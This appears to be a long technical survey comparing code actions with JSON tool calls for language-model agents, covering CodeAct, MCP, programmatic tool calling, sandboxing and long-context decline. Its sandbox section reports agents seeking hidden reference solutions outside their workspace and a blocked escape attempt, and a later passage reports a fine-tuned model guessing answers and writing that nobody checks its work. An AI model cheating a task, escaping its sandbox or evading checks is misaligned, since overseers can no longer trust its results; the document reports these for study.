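    cost[shop] = record["amount"] * rate(record["currency"])
best = min(cost, key=cost.get)
print(best, round(cost[best], 2))

OBSERVATION
Oslo 56.24
```

The token counts in the table are based on assumed sizes of 500 tokens for a record, 5 for an exchange rate, 25 for a JSON call, 100 for the program and 10 for its printed line. The instructions, tools and task take up 10,000 tokens, as in the earlier examples. The table leaves out the final answer, which is the same in each case.

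| Form of action | Turns | Tokens added to the context | Input over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One JSON call per turn | 9 | 2,715 | 105,930 |
| Parallel JSON calls | 3 | 2,715 | 35,340 |
| One program | 2 | 110 | 20,110 |

Parallel calls save most of the turns, but all five records still enter the context. With cached input at a tenth of the normal price, the three runs cost about 23,000, 16,000 and 11,600 units. If the user then asks for the second-cheapest shop, the agent with code can print it without calling a tool because `cost` still exists.

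Code actions benefit from two features of programming languages, control flow and data flow. Control flow means loops and conditions. The `for` line repeats the same steps for each shop, so the model doesn't have to request them one by one. Data flow lets one tool's output go into another without the model copying it. Here the currency goes straight from the record to `rate`. A program can pass on a single field of a result, whereas ReWOO's placeholders could pass on only the whole result.

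The program requires the model to know the format of the results in advance. If the description of `price` omits the fields "amount" and "currency", the model first has to print a record and read it, which takes another turn. The model also misses anything it doesn't print. If the Oslo record lists the tent as out of stock, this program still recommends Oslo. Wang and colleagues list a related failure, where the agent imagines the content of a variable it never printed. The prompt for their public demonstration told the model to try fewer things at a time instead of putting too much code in one block.

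### Why the interpreter needs isolation

The harness can check every JSON call against a short list of tools, but code can do anything the interpreter permits, including deleting files and sending data over the internet. *Secure code execution*, Hugging Face's guide for its open-source agent library smolagents, lists four things that can lead an agent to run harmful code: a mistake by the model, tampering with the model, hidden instructions in a web page, and misuse of a public agent by an outsider.

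By default, smolagents runs the code on the user's own machine, in a restricted interpreter that Hugging Face wrote. The interpreter loads only software packages that the user has approved, and it stops a loop after a million rounds. A program with permission to use an image library could still fill the disk by saving thousands of pictures. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* states that the restricted interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and recommends a remote sandbox for untrusted code.

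A sandbox is a closed-off environment with its own files and limits. OpenHands, the coding harness from the earlier sections, starts a new Docker container (a common kind of sandbox) for each session. The container has a command line, a Python interpreter and a browser, and shares only the folder the user wants the agent to work on.

Agents sometimes try to cross these boundaries. While preparing *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of engineering simulations, the researchers saw OpenHands agents try to find the reference solutions outside their workspace. They then moved the harness into a container without those files. Furgale and colleagues ran agents on puzzle games and executed each piece of code in a process with no network and very limited file access. Their audit found one escape attempt, which a check on the code had blocked.

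Isolating code in a separate sandbox is less convenient because, as Furgale and colleagues point out, the code receives copies of the data instead of the live objects. The sandbox also protects only against the code itself. If the program calls a tool that sends email, the email is sent whether or not the program runs in a container, so the harness still has to check permissions for each tool call inside the program.

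### Code before CodeAct

Researchers first had models write code to get arithmetic right. In November 2022, *PAL* (program-aided language models) had the model write its reasoning as a Python program and left the calculation to an interpreter. It scored 72% on GSM8K, a school math benchmark, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Others extended the idea from calculation to taking actions. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes ViperGPT, which answered questions about pictures by writing code that called vision software, and Code as Policies, which turned plain-language instructions into programs that called a robot's control functions. Voyager wrote programs to play Minecraft.

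Most of these systems wrote one complete program and failed if it didn't work the first time. Voyager could revise its code, but Wang and colleagues object that it had to write a whole skill, such as crafting a stone sword, before it saw any result, so the model had to anticipate everything that might go wrong while looking for stone. A CodeAct agent can run one line to look for stone, read the output and then decide what to write next. CodeAct in effect puts PAL's programs inside ReAct's loop. Another system, TaskWeaver, had used code for an agent's actions a few months earlier, but Wang and colleagues criticize it for offering only a few examples as evidence.

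### Single calls

Wang and colleagues tested 17 models, eight open and nine commercial, in two experiments. The models are all from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are outdated, and only the comparison between formats is still of interest.

The first experiment used API-Bank, a benchmark of everyday tools such as calendars. Each task required a single call, so code's control flow and data flow gave it no advantage. Each model wrote the call in three formats: a Python function call, a JSON object and a line of text in a fixed format. Code was best for eight models, JSON for five and text for four.

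The open models did badly with JSON. Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters got 38.1% of calls right with code, 37.3% with text and 8.5% with JSON. But the November 2023 version of GPT-4 got 82.7% right with JSON and 76.7% with code. Wang and colleagues suspect that some commercial models had special training for JSON calls. The timing fits, since OpenAI released its first models trained for tool calling in June 2023. So for a single call, code had no general advantage, and a model's training mattered more than the format.

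### Eighty-two longer tasks

For the second experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote a benchmark called M³ToolEval. Its 82 tasks cover web browsing, finance, travel planning, science and information processing, and typically need several calls to several tools. The prompt had no solved examples. At each turn the model could act or propose an answer, and a run ended only after a correct answer or ten turns. The table gives success rates in percent and the average number of turns for eight of the models.

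| Model | Code | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 74.4, 5.5 turns | 52.4, 7.6 turns | 53.7, 7.7 turns |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1, 6.6 | 56.1, 7.6 | 45.1, 8.0 |
| Claude 2 | 54.9, 7.2 | 39.0, 8.3 | 29.3, 8.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 51.2, 7.0 | 26.8, 8.8 | 20.7, 9.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 22.0, 8.8 | 19.5, 9.1 | 11.0, 9.5 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7, 8.8 | 31.7, 8.6 | 24.4, 8.9 |
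| Lemur 70B (open) | 13.4, 9.1 | 15.9, 9.3 | 12.2, 9.4 |
| Llama-2 70B (open) | 11.0, 9.1 | 3.7, 9.8 | 3.7, 9.8 |

The newer GPT-4 solved 61 tasks with code, 43 with JSON and 44 with text, a gap too large to be due to chance. Code had the best success rate for 12 of the 17 models, counting two for which all three formats tied, one of them at zero. Six of the eight open models solved no more than 5% of the tasks in any format. Since one task is 1.2 percentage points, their results can't show which format is better. The evidence for code therefore comes mainly from the commercial models, seven of which did best with it.

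The gap in turns looks larger than it is because a failed run normally lasted all ten turns, which raises the average for formats that fail more often. If every failed run lasted ten turns, the newer GPT-4 needed about 4.0 turns per solved task with code, 5.4 with JSON and 5.7 with text.

The rules also favored code. The instructions for JSON and text included the rule "You can only invoke one tool at a time", while the instructions for code encouraged the model to use loops and conditions. With a limit of ten turns, an agent that needed nine turns to compare five shops would have had one left to correct a mistake. Some of the JSON failures may have been runs that ran out of turns. OpenAI's parallel calls already existed when the paper came out, and comparing code with them would have been a harder test. Wang and colleagues counted turns but not tokens, so the experiment doesn't directly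 measure cost.

### Learning from error messages

When a program fails, the model can use the error message to fix it. Python prints the type of error and the line where it happened, and nobody has to write these messages for each tool. If the Paris shop doesn't stock the tent and its record has no "amount" field, the program stops with `KeyError: 'amount'`. The model can then add a condition that skips such shops and run the program again. The Leeds price is already in `cost` because the loop reached that shop first.

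This works well for programs that only look things up. If a program places an order and then fails on a later line, the order still stands, and running the program again would place a second one.

Wang and colleagues also used such corrections as training data. They had GPT-3.5, Claude and GPT-4 solve tasks with code and kept about 7,100 successful runs, favoring those in which the model made an error and then fixed it. They dropped runs in which the model reached the right answer even though every program failed, to avoid teaching a model to write broken code. They then fine-tuned two open 7-billion-parameter models on the runs they kept and about 69,000 ordinary conversations, and called the result CodeActAgent.

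In a multi-turn benchmark, the version based on Mistral solved 32.4% of the tasks that were of a kind it hadn't trained on, compared with 9.7% for the standard Mistral chat model and 23.0% for a model with the same fine-tuning but without the code runs. The code runs therefore accounted for somewhat less than half of the gain. On M³ToolEval, the Mistral-based version's success rate rose from zero to 12.2%.

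The Llama-2 version stayed at zero. Asked for the price of a "Legendary Wand" in an imaginary shop, it called no tool and answered 12.34, the prompt's example of the answer format. After a rejection, it tried 123.45 and added "nobody is here to check your work, you can do whatever you want." Wang and colleagues found nothing like this sentence in their own training data and suspect it came from Llama-2's original training.

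### What OpenHands and smolagents did with it

Xingyao Wang, the first author of the CodeAct paper, also led the paper on OpenHands (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a platform whose default agent was CodeActAgent. The agent could run Python, command-line instructions and a small language for controlling a browser. Its library of ready-made Python functions covered only what the model couldn't easily write on its own, such as code to replace particular lines in a file.

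OpenHands has since partly returned to structured tool calls. In November 2024, *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* (Neubig and Wang, 2024) announced a switch to the model providers' tool calling, so the agent's code was now sent inside a structured call. The new version fixed 53% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a record at the time according to the company. It also used a new Claude model, so the score doesn't show what the switch contributed. By 2026, according to *MDGYM* (2026), the default tools were a terminal, a file editor, a task tracker and a browser, and no longer included general-purpose Python actions.

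Furgale and colleagues call a shell command a weak form of code action, because it can loop and pipe one program's output into another. But shell commands handle only text, and the agent has to save a result to a file to keep it for later.

In smolagents, code is still the default, but developers can choose JSON calls instead. Hugging Face tells users that research has shown code to be much better than JSON, and illustrates the claim with a figure from the CodeAct paper. The JSON agents in that paper could make only one call at a time. Other developers have been more cautious. Furgale and colleagues examined fourteen agent frameworks in July 2026 and found that all of them could run shell commands or code in some form. Seven, including OpenHands and Codex, offered notebook-style code actions or something similar only as an optional feature.

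## When are code actions better than JSON tool calls in current models?

Code actions work best when a task needs many calls and a program can reduce their results to something short. When a task needs only one or two small calls, or the model has to read each result before choosing the next call, JSON calls usually work as well and can cost less. In most tests on recent commercial models, the choice affected cost more than it affected success rates.

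### Why the idea returned in late 2025

Interest in code actions grew again when agents were given far more tools. Much of the increase came from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents that Anthropic launched in November 2024. A company makes its service available to agents by running an MCP server, a program that lists the service's tools with their descriptions and schemas and executes calls to them. Any harness that supports MCP can use any MCP server. Developers soon connected agents to dozens of servers, and most harnesses put every tool definition into the prompt.

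Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) gives the example of five servers with 58 tools, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens. GitHub's 35 tools account for 26,000 of those tokens. In the forty-turn run from the earlier sections, these definitions would add 2.2 million input tokens to the original 1.96 million. With cached input at a tenth of the normal price, they would raise the cost by 80%, even if the agent never called any of the tools.

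Long results are the other problem. Suppose a user asks an agent to attach a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a customer's record in Salesforce. With JSON calls, the model reads the whole transcript as an observation and then writes it out again as an argument. In a November 2025 post, Anthropic estimated that a two-hour meeting could add 50,000 tokens this way. The copy is output, which costs about five times as much as input, and the model may make mistakes while copying. A program can pass the text along directly:

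```
text = drive.get_document("meeting transcript")
salesforce.update_record(lead, notes=text)
print("attached", len(text), "characters")
```

Two months earlier, Varda and Pai, engineers at the internet company Cloudflare, had proposed the same approach in *Code Mode*. Their harness converts the tools of all connected MCP servers into functions in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. The model receives a single tool, which runs code, and writes programs that call those functions. They argue that models have read code from millions of real projects but only a small, artificial set of tool calls. They reported that agents could handle more tools and more complex ones this way, but they published no measurements. The argument is weaker for models trained extensively on JSON calls. In the 2024 CodeAct tests, the newer GPT-4 made single calls more accurately in JSON than in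 code.

Cloudflare's first version saved tokens on results but still loaded all the function definitions into the context. Anthropic's post suggested storing each tool as a code file in a folder. The agent lists the folder, reads the files it needs and writes a program that uses them. The program can also filter data, for example by fetching a spreadsheet with 10,000 rows and printing five.

Anthropic wrote that loading only the necessary tool definitions reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000, "a time and cost saving of 98.7%". This widely repeated figure comes from one illustrative case, not a measurement across tasks, and it covers only part of what an agent reads. If the forty-turn run carried 150,000 extra tokens of definitions, it would cost 1,070,200 units with cached input at a tenth of the normal price. Cutting the definitions to 2,000 tokens would lower the cost to 345,000 units.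 The saving would be only 68% because the agent would still have to read its history and write its replies.

*Code Mode* (Carey, February 2026), a follow-up under the same title, applied the idea to Cloudflare's own programming interface, which has more than 2,500 operations. Describing each one as an MCP tool would take 1.17 million tokens. Cloudflare's server instead offers two tools, *search* and *execute*, which take up about 1,000 tokens. Cloudflare reports this as a 99.9% reduction, but the larger set of descriptions would not have fit in a context window of a million tokens. In an example that took four tool calls, the model protects a website from an attack. It first writes a program that searches the interface's specification for firewall operations and returns a short list, then writes another that calls the ones it needs.

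### Loading tools on demand

Anthropic and OpenAI also offer tool search, which lets an agent avoid loading every tool definition without using code actions. The harness leaves most definitions out of the prompt, and the model looks up tools by name or description. The service then adds the full definitions of the matching tools to the context, and the model calls them in JSON as usual.

In Anthropic's example, tool search cut the starting context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In the company's tests with large sets of MCP tools, it also raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of the stronger Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Anthropic says the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel".

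In the forty-turn run, the 55,000 tokens of definitions cost 269,500 units, with cached input at a tenth of the normal price. Using a 500-token search tool and loading 3,000 tokens of definitions in the first turn would cost about 17,000 units, plus the extra turn for the search. The Model Context Protocol documentation suggests switching to search when definitions exceed a threshold such as 1 to 5% of the context window, and adding new definitions at the end to keep the prompt cache intact.

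Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) combined tool search with code actions. Red Hat gave Claude Opus the same task twice, once with 38 tools as JSON definitions and once with a single tool for running Python, through which the model could look up the others. The single tool cut definitions from about 15,000 tokens per turn to 220, and the largest context from 49,697 tokens to 36,518. But the agent, which had no failed calls with JSON, now had to look up tools and repeat some calls, so it took 25 turns instead of 21 and made 15 calls instead of 10.

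Red Hat reports a 53% reduction in token overhead from this one comparison, but its figures suggest that the action format wasn't the only cause. An agent that only appends to its context writes each token to the cache about once, so its total cache writes should roughly equal its largest context. The JSON run wrote 321,053 tokens to the cache, more than six times its largest context, and the code run wrote 119,804, more than three times its largest. Both runs apparently lost their cached context several times and had to write it again.

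### How programmatic tool calling works

Anthropic released programmatic tool calling, its name for letting the model call tools from code, in November 2025. OpenAI followed with GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 lists the feature for the newer models too. In Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the developer marks the tools that programs may call, and a run then goes as follows:

1. The model writes a Python program, which Anthropic's service starts in a sandbox.
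2. When the program reaches a tool call, it pauses, and the harness receives the call with a label linking it to the program.
3. The harness executes the call and sends back the result.
4. The program receives the result and continues to its next call.
5. When the program finishes, the model reads what it printed.

When the model writes a program, the harness executes as many tool calls as it would with JSON, but the model runs only before and after them. In Anthropic's example, the task is to find which of twenty employees exceeded their travel budget. With JSON calls, more than 2,000 expense items enter the context, and the model has to add them up. If it writes a program instead, it reads only the names and totals of the two or three people who overspent.

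OpenAI's version uses JavaScript. Unlike in CodeAct's notebook, variables disappear when a program ends because, according to OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, every program starts in a fresh environment. Anthropic lets the harness reuse a sandbox and keep its state.

Anthropic's own measurements show savings well below 98.7%:

| Work | Effect of programmatic tool calling |
|---|---|
| Complex research tasks | 37% fewer tokens |
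| Project management with 75 tools | 38% fewer billed input tokens, same accuracy |
| Web research benchmarks | 24% fewer input tokens, 11% better results |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | About 8% higher cost, same scores |
| Production requests with 10 to 49 tools | Typically 20 to 40% fewer tokens |

In τ²-bench, the agent makes only one or two sequential calls per turn, so a program has nothing to combine, and writing and starting it adds overhead. Anthropic advises developers who are unsure to measure billed input tokens with and without the feature on a sample of their own traffic.

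### Fourteen models on 309 tasks

The most extensive comparison of code actions and JSON tool calls is *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, August 2026), which tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a function-calling benchmark. Each task gives the model a request and some function definitions, and the model has to make the right calls with the right arguments. In the code version, the model received the functions as a Python module and wrote one script that called them.

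The researchers also ran three smaller tests. The first had 52 tasks with chains of 2 to 20 calls, where each call needed the previous call's result. The second had 32 tasks that required 7 to 48 independent calls. The third had 31 tasks, to which they added unrelated tool definitions until the model had 128 tools to choose from. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the models, with JSON first and code second.

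| Model | All 309 tasks | Chains | 128 definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5, 86.1 | 80.8, 96.2 | 90.3, 87.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8, 84.8 | 80.8, 94.2 | 83.9, 80.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9, 85.8 | 88.5, 73.1 | 87.1, 77.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2, 82.8 | 96.2, 90.4 | 71.0, 80.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5, 84.1 | 98.1, 96.2 | 71.0, 80.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3, 55.0 | 76.9, 80.8 | 87.1, 80.6 |
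| GPT-4.1 | 81.9, 62.1 | 98.1, 40.4 | 80.6, 64.5 |
| Average of all 14 | 78.6, 77.0 | 87.9, 85.3 | 81.3, 78.1 |

Patel and colleagues report that code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models on the main test. JSON still had a slightly higher average because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost 20 to 27 points with code. These three models wrote line breaks as a backslash followed by the letter n, which made Python reject any script longer than one line. Excluding these models, code averaged 82.3% and JSON 78.0%.

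In this experiment, such errors did more damage than usual because the harness ended the run as soon as the script finished or failed. In an ordinary agent loop, the model could have read the syntax error and tried again, as CodeAct agents do.

Patel and colleagues' data don't fit well with their conclusion that success with code depends on a model's generation. GPT-5.4-mini came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which both wrote proper line breaks. Their tables also contradict their statement that code matches or beats JSON for all five Anthropic models in all three smaller tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15 points lower with code on chains, and four of the five Anthropic models did worse with code when given 128 definitions.

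With chains of calls, seven models did better with JSON, six with code, and one scored the same with both. Patel and colleagues report that code's advantage grows with chain length and reaches 18.8 points at 12 or more calls. But no table breaks the results down by length, and only ten of the 52 tasks had 13 or more calls.

Code has a clearer advantage when a task needs a very large number of independent calls. Up to 48 calls, ten of the models made every call correctly in both formats, while GPT-5 scored 71.9% with JSON and 96.9% with code. In an additional test, Claude Sonnet 5 made up to 70 JSON calls in one reply without omitting any, but it completed only 75% of the tasks at 72 calls and none at 100. With code it completed all of them, since a loop over 100 items is no longer than a loop over ten. GPT-5.6 Sol handled 100 JSON calls without trouble.

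Code used fewer tokens than JSON only above about 26 independent calls, because code needed longer instructions while each JSON call added tokens to the reply. At 48 calls, JSON used 5,097 tokens and code used 3,535. For chained calls, code used 1.5 times as many input tokens as JSON.

These thresholds don't apply to agents with real tools, because the benchmark's functions only returned their own arguments. A program had no long results to filter out, and filtering accounts for most of the saving in Anthropic's examples. With expense records or web pages, a program could be the better choice after a handful of calls.

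The empty functions also changed what the chains tested. In one task, the model had to compute the circumference of a circle with a radius of 7 and use it as the side of a square. Its script called the circle function, which returned no circumference, so the script calculated 2π × 7 itself and passed the number to the next function. An agent can't get a diary entry or an exchange rate this way. The chains therefore measured whether a model could write correct calls when it could predict every result. They provide little evidence about the benefit of passing a real result from one tool to the next, or about the risk that the result has an unexpected format.

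### Coding agents with a single tool

Coding agents can already run code, so they may not need separate tools for reading and editing files. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested this in July in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. They ran each agent with its usual tools, with a command line but no editing tools, and with a single tool that runs Python and shell code and keeps variables between calls.

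The agents made three attempts at each of 93 computing tasks, such as processing data and running numerical algorithms, and 100 real bugs from SWE-bench. The table compares the agent that had only the code tool with the cheaper of the other two versions, which was the command-line version for computing tasks and the version with the usual tools for bugs.

| Tasks | Agent | Cost | Input tokens | Output tokens | Success rate |
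|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Claude Code | −24.6% | −33.6% | −2.9% | no change |
| Computing | Codex | −6.7% | −15.8% | −2.7% | +2.5 points |
| Bugs | Claude Code | +14.4% | +26.0% | +39.9% | −1.7 points |
| Bugs | Codex | −19.9% | −24.8% | −0.7% | +0.3 points |

The cost changes of −6.7% and +14.4% were within the noise, as were all the differences in success. On these tasks, the set of tools affected how much a solution cost but hardly affected whether the agent found one.

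Yang, Yu and Desell give three reasons for the differences in cost. The first is that editing files through code is awkward. Claude Code's normal editing tool takes the old text and the new text, while an agent with only a code tool has to write a script that opens the file, replaces the text and saves it. This raised Claude Code's output by 40% on bugs, and by more on bugs that involved more editing.

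Most of the 14.4% extra cost of using only code came from long attempts at bugs that the agent did not reliably fix. On the 49 bugs that all three versions of Claude Code usually solved, using only code cost 4.1% more, but it still produced 44% more output.

Codex saved money because its programs did more per call and returned less text. It made 17.1 tool calls per bug with only the code tool and 22.9 with its usual tools, in about the same number of model requests. The paper's introduction instead reports more calls per request for the code tool. The typical result was about the same length with either setup, but code prevented the longest ones. On one bug in the web framework Django, a broad keyword search with the usual tools hit Codex's limit of about 40,000 characters per result. The agent with only the code tool searched more narrowly and received 1,514 characters.

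The size of these savings depends on how rereading is priced. The formula, as described, charges the full price for input, apart from a discount for the shared beginning of the prompt. At current cached prices, rereading would make up less of the total cost and output would make up more, which would probably reduce the saving for Codex and increase the extra cost for Claude Code. Since two agents with different built-in tools produced opposite results on the same bugs, a developer can't assume that either result applies to a third agent.

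### Tests with real tools

Stronger evidence for code comes from a benchmark with working MCP servers. In *HyperTool*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one tool that accepts a block of code, which can call the servers' ordinary tools. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on 10,422 successful runs that a stronger model had produced with this tool. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on runs with one JSON call at a time, using the same practice tasks, stronger model and filtering.

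On MCP-Universe, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 33.3% of the tasks with code and 20.9% with single calls. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 35.3% and 24.2%. The table shows where the smaller model's gain came from, with the average tokens per run for the two domains in which code and single calls differed most.

| Domain | Single calls | Code | Tokens, single calls and code |
|---|---|---|---|
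| Financial analysis | 32.5% | 62.5% | 916,000 and 199,000 |
| Code repositories | 7.1% | 25.0% | |
| Maps and navigation | 25.7% | 28.6% | |
| Web search | 16.0% | 18.0% | 861,000 and 1,379,000 |

The percentages correspond to 32 and 51 solved tasks out of 153, and 12 of the 19 additional tasks were in financial analysis. Such tasks involve fetching figures from several sources and calculating with them, which a program does well. In web search, the agent used 60% more tokens with code and solved one more task. Du and colleagues interpret the extra tokens as deeper exploration, but with so small a gain, the tokens could equally have been wasted.

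As in the CodeAct experiment, the JSON agent made its calls step by step. It also had to stop at 50 calls or 128,000 tokens of context. Du and colleagues credit part of the gain to code getting around these limits, so an agent that made parallel JSON calls might have narrowed the gap. The practice tasks also required combining results from several tools, which favors code.

The models in these tests wrote a new program for each task. *Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ABCAgent, an agent that reuses its programs for similar tasks. For a new task, it first tries an old program with new values, and it edits the program only if that fails. Before accepting a program, the agent runs it on variations of the original task to check that it is general enough.

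Qi and colleagues compared ABCAgent with an agent based on Claude Code, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code can also write programs, so the experiment tests the reuse of programs rather than code against JSON. On school math problems generated from templates, ABCAgent solved 92.6% of the problems without writing a new program. It was slightly more accurate than the Claude Code agent (98.3% against 97.3%) at about a seventh of the cost. On the telecom part of τ²-bench, ABCAgent succeeded in all four attempts on 71.9% of the tasks, compared with 47.4% for the Claude Code agent, at about a thirteenth of the cost.

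Reuse did not help when tasks had less in common. On the varied questions of GAIA, ABCAgent cost about 10% more and solved 72.7% of the tasks, compared with 76.4%. On WorkArena, a set of business software tasks, it cost 2.4 times as much and solved 62.4%, compared with 84.9%. Qi and colleagues describe the two WorkArena success rates as statistically indistinguishable, but by their own calculation a gap this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time.

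### Isolation and permissions

Sandboxes can have holes. Red Hat's system could run programs in Pyodide, a version of Python for web browsers. Outside a browser, a program could use Pyodide's link to JavaScript to reach the computer's files and network, including any passwords stored there. Red Hat found the hole and blocked the link. Cloudflare runs each program in a small isolated environment that starts within milliseconds and has no internet access, so the program can reach the outside world only through the tools. The harness holds the access keys, so the model can't write code that leaks them.

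A sandbox doesn't limit what the tools do, and a person who approves a program may not realize that it sends fifty emails in a loop. The MCP documentation therefore requires the harness to check every call a program makes, as it would a direct call. A person can approve a category of action in advance, such as creating tickets during one run, but the harness must still check each call against that approval. OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for anything that changes data or needs approval.

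A program can also move data between services without the model reading it. Anthropic presents this as a privacy benefit, because a harness can replace email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders and restore them only when the program passes them to another tool. But this also makes it harder to notice when data goes to the wrong place. According to the MCP documentation, developers should treat the results of one server as untrusted input to another. Shortening the program's printed output does not prevent a leak, because the data can leave through a tool call.

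When a program calls a tool, Anthropic also doesn't support strict mode, which guarantees that a JSON call fits its schema. Programs can't use the tools for operating a computer or browser, or tools that Anthropic's service fetches from an MCP server for the developer.

### Results the model has to read

A code action can process a tool's result only if the model can specify in advance what to do with it. This works well for prices, dates and error counts, because the model can write the comparison before it receives the values. A program can't easily judge whether a web page answers a question or whether a customer's complaint is justified.

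The vendors' advice on web research differs for this reason. OpenAI recommends direct calls for searches where each result should influence the next decision, and for answers that need exact citations. Anthropic lists search as a strong use for programs. Its gains came from having code filter the search results before the model read them, so the model could still choose the next query. If the program also chose the queries, the model would have to guess what the first results would contain when it wrote the program, as it does when it writes a fixed plan.

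Code that processes a tool's results depends on their format, but an MCP server doesn't have to describe it. When the description is missing, the MCP documentation advises handling the result as plain text or having a small model extract the fields, though extraction takes time and may introduce errors. OpenAI recommends calling tools without a described format directly, so the model can inspect the results.

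Most agents need both forms, and a weak model may struggle to choose between them. When Du and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use ordinary calls for single steps and code for longer ones, it solved 26.9% of tasks, compared with 33.3% when every call went through code. In its guide, OpenAI advises developers not to rely on a general instruction such as "use Programmatic Tool Calling efficiently" to settle the choice. In the guide's example, a program compares stock with demand for a product and returns the shortage, and the model uses direct calls only to get approval before changing the inventory.

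## How does a growing context make an agent less reliable?

As its context fills up, a model gets worse at finding and combining the facts it needs. On every turn, an agent also rereads its earlier mistakes and any instructions that outsiders have hidden in web pages, files or emails. Summarizing the history shortens the context, but the summary may leave out rules the user set.

### Finding facts in a long context

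The weights that attention gives to earlier tokens always add up to the same total. Suppose the token holding the fact the model needs gets 1,000 times as much weight as each other token. It receives half of the total among 1,000 other tokens, but only about 1% among 100,000. This example shows why length can matter but not how much, because real models combine many attention steps and learn to pick out relevant text more sharply.

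The position of information in the context also matters. *MatClaw* (2026), which describes an agent for materials research, cites the 2023 "lost in the middle" finding by Nelson Liu and colleagues that models did worse when the relevant information was in the middle of a long context. In *Context Rot* (2025), the database company Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

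A longer input can make a model less accurate even when it still finds the relevant facts. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested this by inserting filler, either essays or blank space, between the evidence for a problem and the question. Two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, solved fewer problems with the filler, even when they could still repeat the evidence exactly.

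Long inputs also make models more likely to invent answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Every model did worse at the longer length except one very weak model, whose score rose slightly, probably by chance. Most models also made up answers more often when asked about things the documents never mentioned. The rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4% for GLM 4.5 Air and from 41.7% to 53.9% for Llama 3.3 70B.

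### Agents with more to read

These tests give the model a finished text, but an agent gathers its context as it works. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested ReAct agents on 15 kinds of office and data tasks. In one, the agent reads course pages and emails and compiles a spreadsheet of final exams. The instructions stay the same, but the researchers add courses, emails and distractions until the data grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The table gives success rates in percent, with 75 runs per cell.

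| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Length accounts for only part of the decline. An agent with 32 times as much data has more exams to find and more chances to miss one. At 256,000 tokens, the data also exceeded Claude Opus 4.5's context window of 200,000, so the harness cut off the oldest text.

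Zeng and colleagues read the runs and found that agents forgot earlier instructions, subtly altered facts, and stopped searching too early. Once the data passed 96,000 tokens, the number of tool calls did not increase for most models, although there was more to read. Context management, such as clearing old tool results or calling tools from code, raised success rates and generally helped the commercial models more than the open ones.

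*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separates the effect of context length from that of the number of steps. It tested agents on tasks of 2 to 32 steps with the normal history, a compressed history, or extra text added as padding. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the normal history, 50% with the compressed one and 33% with padding. At these rates, an agent that succeeds at 90% of two-step tasks would succeed at 61% of 32-step tasks with the normal history and 36% with the compressed one.

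The normal history did best at every task length. Padding lowered success but did not make it fall faster as tasks got longer, which suggests that the number of dependent steps caused the decline. Compression made the decline steeper, presumably because it removed something that later steps needed.

Compression can help if it follows the structure of the task. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), the agent opens a separate branch for each subtask and keeps only a summary when the branch ends. In tests that combined up to 50 questions into one task, its lead over a ReAct agent with a million-token window grew with the number of questions. The questions were independent, so the agent could discard its work on one before starting the next.

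In *AgentLongBench* (2026), by contrast, the agent solves puzzles in which every earlier clue matters. At most history lengths, models that read the full history beat versions that stored it in a memory system and retrieved parts of it.

### How far the newest models have closed the gap

Models with windows of a million tokens differ widely in how well they use them. One test asks for a particular item among eight similar ones in a very long text. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at about a million tokens, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%. Newer versions don't always do better. CodingFleet gives 74.0% for the later GPT-5.5 but 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. With a single item to find, GPT-5.5 reached 96% and Gemini 3 99%, so simple search tests can make a model look more reliable than it is.

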